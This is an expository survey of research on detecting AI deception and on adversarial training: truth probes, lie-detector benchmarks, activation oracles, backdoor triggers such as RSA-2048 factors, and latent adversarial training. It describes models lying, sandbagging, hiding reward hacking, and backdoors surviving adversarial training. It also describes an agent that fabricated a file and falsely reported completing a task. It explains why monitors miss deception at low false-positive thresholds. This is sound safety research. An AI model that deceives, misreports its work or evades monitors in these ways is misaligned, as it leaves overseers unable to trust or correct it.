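Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. These results fit the idea that the loss of accuracy depends on how prominent the distraction is to the model.

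The clearest failure involved political statements with two independent labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. When the question was about accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning more closely. Canavan and colleagues could detect this because they had both labels. Someone using such a method on claims that nobody can check would have neither, and the failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

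The methods also had trouble detecting questions without an answer. On a mixture of mathematics problems and statements of political values, their confidence was about the same for both. Combining many probes, or adding some labelled examples from an easier task, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

The methods also had difficulty when dangerous examples were rare. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on sets in which at least 99% of the sequences were safe. No method trained on such a set scored above 0.75 AUROC. A probe trained on labels from a much easier task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

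## Truth probes and lie detectors trained with labels

Canavan and colleagues used labels from a much easier task to find malicious commands that their unsupervised methods had missed. Supervised probing relies on such labels. Researchers train a probe on statements whose truth they already know, then apply it to cases where the model is wrong or lying. With labels, the probe no longer depends on truth being the most prominent feature. But people can label only the cases they can check, and a probe that works on those may fail on the rest.

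### Three probes that training cannot tell apart

Most supervised probes use logistic regression. If h is the list of activations at one point in the model, the probe estimates the probability that a statement is true as:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0.

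A real model has thousands of activations at each point, but two are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the first is 1 when the model represents a statement as true and −1 when it represents it as false. The second is 1 when the model is about to call the statement true and −1 when it is about to call it false. Here are three probes with b = 0:

| Weights | True statement, honest answer (1, 1) | False statement, honest answer (−1, −1) | True statement, lie (1, −1) |
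|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| (2, 2) | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| (0, 4) | 98% | 2% | 2% |

All three work equally well on honest answers, where the two activations always agree. Only the first, a direct translator, still works when the model lies. The third just predicts what the model will say. Training usually penalises large weights, so it would produce the second, which gives every lie a probability of 50%.

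The approach works best if truth has a fixed direction in a model's activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark provided early support for this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Using simple statements about city locations and the meanings of Spanish words, they found that language models represent truth linearly, so a weighted sum of activations can separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained with labels can still mistake negation for falsehood, as some contrast-consistent probes did. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes later work in which a second direction, representing whether a sentence is negated, helped to distinguish negation from falsehood.

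### Answering as Alice or as Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether probes follow the truth or the model's output. The researchers fine-tuned eight open language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic error when the prompt contains "Bob". In addition problems with Bob, the model accepts the right answer with its first digit raised by one, so it agrees that 23 + 45 = 78. In geography questions with Bob, it places any city east of Greenwich, such as Sydney, in the northern hemisphere.

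In the most demanding test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. How they measured difficulty depended on the subject. For example, sums counted as harder if the smaller number was large, and questions about cities counted as harder if the city had a small population.

| What the probe learned from | AUROC on hard questions |
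|---|---|
| Bob's wrong answers | 0.53 |
| Alice's easy questions | 0.79 |
| Correct answers, tested on Alice's hard questions | 0.87 |

The best method therefore recovered about three quarters of the gap between the first and last rows: (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53). When the researchers trained it on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested it on all of Bob's, it recovered 89%.

Since Alice's answers are correct, these probes could have learned to predict the output, like the third probe in the toy example. Whether they did depended on which of the network's layers they read. Each layer works on the activations of the one before. In the middle layers, probes mostly followed the truth even when Bob's name appeared, but in later layers some matched Bob's answers instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe was nearly as accurate as at the best layer,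 measured on questions like those in its training. This rule needs no examples of Bob's answers, so developers could apply it to a model whose lies they had not yet found.

The labels helped. Contrast-consistent search, which doesn't use them, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions. Its supposed advantage is that it can learn from unlabelled questions.

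This is the closest experimental copy of the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed. The model gives wrong answers but demonstrably has the right ones, because the same network gives them as Alice. The labels cover only easy cases in which the model is honest, and the test covers hard cases in which it is not. The copy still differs from the original in several ways:

- Bob follows a simple rule and isn't trying to deceive anyone. Nothing in the training rewards a model for working out what a human evaluator would believe, so it has little reason to develop a human simulator.
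- Fine-tuning on Alice's answers gave the model practice in representing the truth about these questions.
- The hard questions involve ordinary sums and cities. They don't test whether a probe can translate concepts that people lack.
- Nobody trained the models to hide their knowledge from a probe.

The headline figure is also an average. On one set of science questions, the method that recovered 75% overall recovered only 40%.

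### From truth to deception

A truth probe needs a statement to assess, but a model can also deceive people by leaving something out or underperforming on purpose. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, therefore trained probes to detect deception. They put the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, and trained a probe to tell the two cases apart. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their tests on Llama 3.3 70B, which included one scenario where the model conceals insider trading and another where it deliberately does badly on safety evaluations.

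The Apollo group reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Cooney repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports even weaker transfer on a model with 8 billion parameters, where a probe trained on the Apollo group's role-play examples scored only 0.606 AUROC at detecting deliberate underperformance.

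The training data leave it unclear what these probes detect. If the honest and dishonest examples differ only in the instruction, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts in probes from earlier research. In one test, a model had to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, was in round brackets and so broke the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, 11, was in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 AUROC, which means they usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The remaining probe did well on this test but ranked answers backwards in others.

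The researchers also told models to play characters such as a conspiracy theorist, then placed a true and a false answer after the same instruction. One of the Apollo probes had scored 0.862 when only the false answers followed such an instruction. When the true answers followed it too, the probe scored 0.438, slightly worse than chance.

Von Klinski and colleagues fixed much of this by adding examples in which the model is instructed to give a wrong answer. Their new probe scored 0.976 on the role-play test with Llama 3.3 70B. This score does not rule out other shortcuts. Another group's probe on a newer model, Gemma 4, passed all three of that group's tests for particular shortcuts almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on role-play.

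### Four kinds of lie

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built a broader test, Liars' Bench, in 2025. Moustafa and colleagues used four of its settings to test probes that had trained partly on DolusChat, a collection of invented, omitted and exaggerated information. These are the AUROC scores for logistic regression on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters:

| How the model lies | One fifth of the way through the layers | Two thirds of the way through | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
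|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be something it is not, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations usually contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers, but a probe trained on other kinds of lies often fails to use that information. More complicated probes did not solve the problem, and no single kind of lie worked best as training data in every setting.

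The probe does worse than chance in the bottom row, where a score of 0.13 means it rates an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 87% of the time. The original study found the same reversal on Llama. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that models represent these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications. Obedience might be a simpler explanation, since safety training rewards a model for withholding dangerous knowledge, so denying that knowledge may look like compliance. When von Klinski and colleagues tested probes on cases where truth and compliance conflicted, one trained on DolusChat had the lowest score of all, 0.032.

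### Why clear examples are scarce

A low score is evidence against a probe only if the labels are right. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the examples they need most: cases where a model strategically tries to give someone a false belief. Chughtai had worked on the Apollo probes.

Something can deceive without planning to. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model that gives wrong answers whenever it sees a trigger may be more like the opossum than like a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will think. The same doubt applies to Bob, so a good detector of strategic deception might correctly not flag him.

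It is also unclear whether a model is lying when it says something false in role-play. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent with a reason to lie to the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if it were writing fiction, describing a rigid posture and racing pulse. When the researchers asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. An actor who speaks false lines isn't deceiving the audience, and a model may treat these scenarios the same way. The insider-trading scenario also gives the model a character to play.

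Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even when they tried to talk it out of the role, so its false statement might be sincere. The first setting in Liars' Bench relies on a similar instruction. Smith and colleagues also found a problem with an early version of the questions about dangerous knowledge. Gemma 3 often chose a wrong answer and then said it had done so to obstruct the user, which makes these answers poor examples of deception.

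They considered several ways round these difficulties. Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, without considering whether it intends to deceive, but they would still have to establish what it believes. Researchers could take labels from the model's written reasoning, but any deception missing from that reasoning would be labelled honest. They could train a model to hold a known belief, but would need to check that the training had worked. They could also ask the model whether it had lied, but this would not reveal the deception if the model kept up the lie.

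Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, but they argue that nobody can currently test whether it does. A developer would need such a test before relying on the detector to decide whether to pause a release or clear a suspicious model.

### Lies with better evidence of belief

Cooney tried to get more reliable labels by using 13 specially trained models. One believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", so the belief affects its work as well as its written reasoning. The study kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the belief.

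Every detector that didn't read the reasoning did much worse on these models than on models that had merely been told to lie. An Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold probably explains part of the loss. A probe that read the model's activations as it answered "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

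Some models lie without researchers having trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often make false claims about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, took the 100 that one of the models answered least accurately, and kept 90 for the final test.

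The simplest lie detector, which asked a censored model whether its own answer was false, worked best and was nearly as accurate as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well with less computation. This is good evidence that probes can detect falsehoods that arise from ordinary commercial training. But the censored model did little to conceal its false answers, since it identified them when asked.

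In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results so far. They suspected that earlier probes had too little data and read too few activations, so they assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts and built larger probes that combine activations from many layers and words. Nearly all the training lies contradicted a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the conversation. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone.

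On politically censored answers, every type of probe reached at least 0.98 AUROC on all but the smallest of six models. The researchers used only answers that another model had rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, which made the task easier. They also tested probes on seven of the models from Cooney's study and an eighth that they trained. Two of these models could give the same denial of the same goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. The probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, about 0.81 and 0.83 on the two trained to hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one trained to underperform at mathematics.

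More data and larger probes therefore overcame much of the earlier failure. However, a method without a probe did about as well on these models, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. This method compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word after a question about whether it had responded truthfully.

The researchers had trained the eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on the free plan. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate, but it flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no such goal. If so, the probe is right about what the model represents at that moment. An auditor who tested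 only the free plan would still miss the goal.

### A high AUROC and few lies caught

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases, but anyone using the detector also has to choose a score above which to investigate. Suppose a detector scores 100 lies and 1,000 honest answers. Twenty honest answers score higher than every lie, and the other 980 score lower. A random lie outranks a random honest answer 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. If the operators accept a false-positive rate of at most 1%, or ten false alarms, the detector catches no lies, because any threshold low enough to catch one would also flag those twenty honest answers.

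Low false-positive rates are important when lies are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is a lie, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate that checks a million answers raises about 10,000 false alarms and catches at most 100 lies.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in more realistic work. They gave AI agents tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment services, and pressured them with conflicting orders or faulty tools. One agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment, so it created its own text file with the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. A judge model compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done.

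The researchers then tested a probe for explicit false claims on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs by Gemini models. Its AUROC was 0.979.

| False-positive rate | Deceptive runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

Thirty of the 37 deceptive runs scored between the 1% and 5% thresholds. This hardly affects the AUROC, because they still scored higher than nearly all the honest cases, but a monitor using the 1% threshold to limit false alarms would miss all 30. With so few deceptive runs, the exact percentages are uncertain.

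The share of honest runs with a false alarm could be higher than these rates, because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn but successes per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so if errors were independent, a 1% rate per turn would produce a false alarm in about 15% of honest runs (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

The researchers passed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. Such a probe may detect that a report contradicts the record, but it has no access to information in Gemini's activations that was left out of the transcript.

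### Detectors that give an answer

A score can indicate that something is wrong without revealing what the model knows. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) adapted a technique in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and look for a stronger reaction to it. The method takes questions that a model answers correctly and computes the average difference between activations at the right option and at the wrong ones. On a new question, it picks the option whose activations best match this difference.

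In eight models instructed to hide what they knew, this method identified the concealed answer with 70–87% balanced accuracy, where chance is 25%. Adding the pattern to a wrong option made Gemma 2 choose that option about 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random patterns. This is evidence that the model uses the information when it answers, which is one of Levinstein and Herrmann's conditions for calling something a belief. When developers had removed knowledge from a model, the signal fell to the level for questions the model had never been able to answer. The method can therefore help distinguish a model hiding an answer from one that doesn't have it. However, Dingeto warns that the method could fail on a model trained to evade it.

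Activation oracles come closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined. They are language models fine-tuned to take a model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training them on about a million examples, which took only 90 hours of computing time on a high-end chip for a 70-billion-parameter model. One oracle can answer many kinds of question, whereas a probe must be trained separately for each property.

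*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that current oracles make things up, give vague answers and are hard to check. An oracle might also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. It would then report only what a reader of the text could have worked out, much like the human simulator. Good answers about facts visible in the text don't show whether an oracle is doing this.

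Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained a model to report on itself through a second personality, the "honest persona". They added a small set of weights, called an adapter, which stays off while the model answers a user. The adapter then switches on, and the honest persona reviews the answer, ending with a pass or a fail. The answer is already complete, so the review cannot affect it.

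They tested this on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and never admit it. One bias favoured answers that mentioned a country's population in brackets.

| Reviewer | Bad answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviewing itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

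The persona evidently used knowledge of the biases that ordinary Llama, given the same answers, didn't have. Its reviews often named the particular bias. Another version did almost as well, although the researchers had left every topic related to reward hacking out of its training data. But they trained each version only once and reported the best result from several ways of asking for the review.

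The most accurate versions of the persona also changed the activations they read, because the adapter was active while the model reread its answer. Keeping the adapter off until the review began lowered average accuracy on bad and clean answers from 96.0% to 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data.

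## Relaxed adversarial training as first proposed

Relaxed adversarial training is meant for a model that has done nothing wrong so far but will behave badly in some situation that never came up in training. Lie detectors and the honest persona help less with such a model because they assess what it has already said. Evan Hubinger worked out the method in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, building on a proposal Paul Christiano made earlier in 2019. Hubinger wrote it at OpenAI that same year with Christiano's guidance. "Inner alignment" refers to his main worry, that a model could learn an objective that matches its reward in training but not elsewhere, while remaining just as competent.

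Christiano asks only that a model always behave acceptably, not that it do its job well in every case. He sets two requirements for the definition of "acceptably". First, developers should be satisfied with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour should not make a hard task much harder. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Ordinary training can then handle average performance, while the worst-case guarantee only has to cover acceptability.

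### Why good behaviour in training is not enough

Developers could simply penalise unacceptable behaviour during ordinary training. Hubinger calculates how much assurance this gives in a favourable case, where every step in training and in use is an independent draw from the same source. Suppose the model behaves acceptably in all n steps of training, and that every rate of misbehaviour seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in m steps of use is then:

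m / (m + n + 1)

After a million steps of training, the chance of a failure is about 1% over ten thousand steps of use, 50% over a million and 91% over ten million. If it takes two failures to cause irreparable harm, the chance of that harm is roughly the square of the chance of one failure, so 1% becomes 0.01%.

A model that misbehaves on purpose is hardly more dangerous under these conditions. If it can only act at random, its best strategy for passing training and then misbehaving at least once succeeds with probability m / (m + n). But this calculation assumes that the model cannot tell deployment from training, and a deceptive model would look for a difference.

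Adversarial training does not wait for bad inputs to turn up by chance:

1. An adversary, which may be a person or another model, searches for an input on which the model behaves unacceptably.
2. Developers penalise the model for what it did on that input.
3. The adversary searches again, now against the updated model.
4. The loop continues until the adversary finds nothing.

If the adversary could find every bad input, the finished model would behave acceptably everywhere. But when a real adversary finds none, it may just have searched badly. One kind of model would also defeat even an adversary that understood it perfectly.

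### A trigger that nobody can forge

Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a number that nobody knows how to factor and that came up in the discussion of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a model does harm if its input contains the number's two prime factors, and behaves well otherwise. The model can check for the factors with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to find them to produce an input that triggers the harm. The model therefore passes every test, and then does harm once somebody publishes the factors.

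The same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. For example, a model might look for signs that the year is 2030. An adversary can include that date in an input but cannot yet supply real news from that year.

Hubinger also considered triggers that might not exist. An adversary can prove that RSA-2048 has factors, but in 2019 it could not have shown that there was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. It therefore could not have shown that a model triggered by one was dangerous. That proof now exists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude and announced it on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and independent mathematicians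 had verified it by the next day. A model from 2019 with this trigger would have passed every adversarial test for seven years.

### Describing an input instead of producing one

Christiano's remedy is to make the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input that would cause bad behaviour instead of producing one. He calls such a description, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges how the model would behave if it met an input of that kind. The personal research notes *low vs high stakes alignment* give the intuition that if the overseer can see a rule inside the model for doing harm when it sees the solution to a puzzle, developers can penalise the rule without solving the puzzle.

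For this to work, two conditions must hold:

- It is still easy enough for a model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
- If there are pseudo-inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary can easily find one.

If the procedure is a test of the claim "this model is acceptable", the condition on the model gives completeness, because good models can pass, and the condition on the adversary gives soundness, because the adversary catches bad models. Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. Allowing more descriptions makes the adversary's search easier, but some descriptions are unfair because even a good model would fail on them. No model could pass on "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", for example, because the description includes the failure. Christiano therefore wanted to restrict what counts as a pseudo-input, allowing "an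 input that contains X" but excluding descriptions that include the failure.

### The penalty, term by term

Hubinger first writes this as a formula. M is the model in training, and Amp(M) is an amplified version of it, in the simplest case a person who can consult M. Amp(M) acts as the adversary by naming the pseudo-input it considers most likely to make M act unacceptably. It then acts as the overseer by judging whether M is unacceptable on that pseudo-input. The penalty is 1 if so and 0 if not.

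This has two weaknesses. Somebody has to draw up the restriction on unfair descriptions, and a far-fetched situation costs the model as much as a likely one. Hubinger deals with both by multiplying two probabilities:

penalty = P(α(x) | x ~ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | α(x), x ~ deploy)

Here x is an input, and "x ~ deploy" means that x is drawn from the inputs the model M will receive in deployment. The adversary's description is α, and α(x) means that x fits it. C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x, and the vertical bar means "given that". The penalty is the probability that an input fits the description, multiplied by the probability that M behaves unacceptably if it does. The overseer estimates both probabilities.

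Suppose the overseer gives these invented estimates for one model:

| Description α | Inputs per million that fit | Chance of unacceptable behaviour on one | Penalty, as unacceptable acts per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Comes from an angry user | 50,000 | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| Makes the model want to kill everyone | 0.000001 | 100% | 0.000001 |

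The adversary gets the highest penalty by describing the factors, so the model's penalty is 9 in a million. If training then cut the chance of misbehaviour on the factors from 90% to 1%, that description would produce a penalty of only 0.1 in a million, and the adversary would switch to describing angry users. There is no longer any need to ban the unfair description, because it produces almost no penalty unless such inputs are likely to occur, in which case developers would want the penalty.

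Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that an input both fits the description and leads to misbehaviour. For any single description, this product can be lower than the true rate of misbehaviour but never higher. If the table covered all of this model's failures, with no overlap, the true rate would be about 9.5 in a million, and the adversary could make the penalty equal to it with the description "contains the factors or comes from an angry user". The penalty equals the true rate whenever the description covers all the misbehaving inputs, even if it also covers others. Hubinger thought the description had to match the misbehaving inputs exactly, and a commenter on his post corrected him.

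But "any input at all" also covers them, and so does "any input on which M misbehaves". With a description like that, the adversary contributes nothing to the search, and the overseer has to do all of it when making its estimate. Hubinger accepts this, since the search has to happen somewhere. He still sees some value in a separate adversary, because it gives the overseer something specific to check and developers can train it to find descriptions the overseer judges dangerous.

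### Why the overseer has to see inside the model

An overseer does not have the factors of RSA-2048, so it cannot run the model on them to estimate the chance of misbehaviour. It has to estimate that chance from the model's internals. Hubinger gives two reasons why this might be feasible. First, a model's behaviour cannot depend on a condition that the model has no way of testing, so the overseer can ignore most conditions. Second, the overseer is an amplified version of the model, so it should have all the information about conditions that the model has.

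The probability that a situation arises is a fact about the outside world, and a rough estimate is often enough. But the overseer can't estimate it without knowing which situation to consider, and that again requires finding out what the model responds to.

Hubinger lists four things the overseer would want to read from the model: the facts it relies on without stating them, the factors that most influence its decisions, how it would behave in situations nobody can create, and its goals. Reading the unstated facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, so a worst-case version of relaxed adversarial training would need much of what a solution to that problem would provide. For situations nobody can create, the Alignment Research Center now hopes to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, without running it on samples.

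The overseer can penalize a model without proving that it is bad. It starts out uncertain and should stay uncertain about any part of the model it cannot understand, so an opaque model is penalized by default. This makes bad models easier to catch, but it also means that a good model must be transparent enough for the overseer to become confident in it, without losing much performance. Hubinger considers the existence of such a model the most critical condition.

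He suggests three ways to get one, probably in combination: better tools for inspecting a trained network, rewards for transparency during training, and a design with separate parts for knowledge of the world, planning and objectives. One commenter doubted that capable systems would divide up like this, because many ways of being intelligent probably don't fit those categories.

### Preventing deception instead of detecting it

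Since the overseer is built from the model it oversees, a deceptive model could produce a deceptive overseer. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. He proposes building the overseer from an earlier version that developers still trust, and checking newer versions before they become able to fool it. If a check finds a problem, developers can use a binary search through the saved versions to find where it began, which takes about ten checks for a thousand versions. They then go back to just before that point and train differently.

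Another commenter objected that penalising a model for failing the overseer's test would teach it to look acceptable, making any remaining bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the test only has to work before a model becomes deceptive, when nothing is trying to beat it. Gradient descent might still happen to find a model that passes for the wrong reasons, which he regards as an ordinary and solvable problem of overfitting.

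Hubinger therefore hoped to use the test to enforce a simpler property that rules out deception. His example is myopia, meaning that a model pursues only the immediate result of its actions. Such a model has no incentive to behave well now in order to act differently later. Developers could look for myopia without listing the situations in which a deceptive model might misbehave. A later commenter reports that Hubinger had come to prefer this version, which doesn't use pseudo-inputs. It is less ambitious than detecting a model that is already deceptive, but somebody still has to recognise myopia from a network's internals. Developers also have to start enforcing myopia before deception appears, because the test may not work afterwards.

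### Whether describing the trigger is any easier

A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that the adversary has a harder job than the model, because finding a solution is typically harder than checking one. The adversary must think of the dangerous situation in advance, while the model only has to recognise it when it occurs. This objection doesn't hold for a deceptive model that has already planned what to wait for, because the plan is somewhere in its activations or weights, where a good enough overseer could read it.

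Relaxed adversarial training does not help with a model that has no plan to deceive yet. Hubinger describes models that behave well only because they have not thought hard enough or do not know enough about their situation. With more time or information, such a model might conclude that deception would serve its goals. The overseer has no trigger to find in the model yet, so it would have to predict what the model would conclude in every situation the model might meet.

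A planned trigger can also be hard to recognize, because a network can implement the same rule in endlessly many ways, and no known method can efficiently tell in general whether two circuits compute the same thing. The notes *low vs high stakes alignment* raise the possibility that developers could lose even the relaxed game.

### Who decides what is unacceptable

The penalty also depends on a reliable judgement of what counts as unacceptable. Hubinger assumes that this distinction is clear enough for a model to learn. But an honest mistake is acceptable and deliberate sabotage presumably is not, and the two can look the same from outside. A model might also learn the overseer's standard and use it to misbehave only where the overseer would see nothing wrong.

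The standard for acceptable behaviour ultimately comes from people, and one commenter worried that they would have to judge, before deployment, future situations they could not understand. He suggested that acceptable behaviour might have to include responding properly to later feedback. People could then correct some of their misjudgements after deployment, but only if the model's early actions left them able to do so.

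### What the guarantee would have been

If everything had worked, developers would have known that the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use was below some limit ε, even if training tended to produce deceptive models. The limit would have to be very low, because even at one in a million per input, a model exactly at the limit would have a 63% chance of at least one unacceptable act over a million inputs. This would not guarantee that the model was useful or free of honest mistakes.

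The guarantee depends on five conditions:

- When the overseer puts the probability below ε, it really is below ε.
- For every model above the limit, there is some description that would stop the overseer from clearing it.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find a good model that is competitive and that the overseer can clear.
- The overseer does not itself behave unacceptably.

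Nobody has shown that any of these holds for a large language model. Hubinger presented them as a way to work out what transparency tools would have to achieve, and thought the approach was unlikely to work without them. Experimenters have since tried a different relaxation, in which the adversary perturbs the model's activations instead of describing an input.

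## Latent adversarial training in practice

Christiano proposed a project to see how reliable ordinary adversarial training could make a model, and Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried it out. Their paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describes a deliberately simple task. One language model added a sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction, and a smaller model, the filter, had to reject any addition in which a character got hurt. The researchers treated every injury that got past the filter as a catastrophe.

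### What training on real inputs achieved

The researchers trained the filter on 166,210 labelled examples and then attacked it in three rounds. First, paid contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter let through. Then GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successful examples. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers added the latest attacks to the training data and trained a new filter.

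They also set a strict threshold for the filter, rejecting any sentence that scored above about 0.2% for injury. This rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but readers liked the remaining sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
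| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

On ordinary stories, the filter missed about 0.08% of injuries before and after adversarial training. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the low miss rate to the strict threshold.

Adversarial training doubled the effort needed to find a failure, but a contractor with the tool could still find one in less than half an hour. The failures contractors found later were milder and often only implied an injury. When the researchers attacked the filter with different strategies, they still got direct descriptions of injury past it. The filter had become better at resisting the kinds of attack it was trained on, which gives little assurance about other kinds.

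A backdoor makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors are harder to train away because an adversary who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to write it by chance. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe an experiment from earlier that year in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors, including one that made a model behave harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor instead of removing it. The adversary found prompts that set off the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and penalising the model on those prompts taught it to recognise the trigger more exactly, so the backdoor survived and became harder to find.

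### An adversary that edits activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022), Adam Jermyn proposed a form of relaxed adversarial training that researchers could run. While the model being trained, the "Agent", processes a harmless input, an adversary called the "Surgeon" changes the Agent's activations rather than describing a class of inputs. Developers then train the Agent to behave well despite the change.

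In the RSA-2048 example, the Surgeon only needs to find the place inside the Agent that switches on the harmful behaviour, which it can do without the factors or even a description of them. Jermyn compares the Surgeon's changes to intrusive thoughts, and says the Agent should learn not to act on a thought of hurting people even when nothing prompted it.

A Surgeon with no restrictions would always make the Agent misbehave. For example, if developers want a language model never to print a certain word, the Surgeon can push the last layer's activations towards that word. Jermyn would keep the Surgeon out of the last few layers, let it change perhaps 10% of the activations in any other layer, and limit the size of each change. He would also keep the Surgeon much simpler than the Agent, because a clever Surgeon might have goals of its own and use its access to teach them to the Agent.

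The method also needs a switch that the Surgeon can find. A deceptive model might in effect encrypt its internal calculations, so Jermyn wants to use the method from the start of training, before deception develops. One commenter asked whether the method would itself encourage encryption, since a model avoids the penalty if the Surgeon can't find its switch. The respondent conceded that this could happen, but hoped that it would be easier for training to make the model robust than to teach it to encrypt.

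### One step of the algorithm

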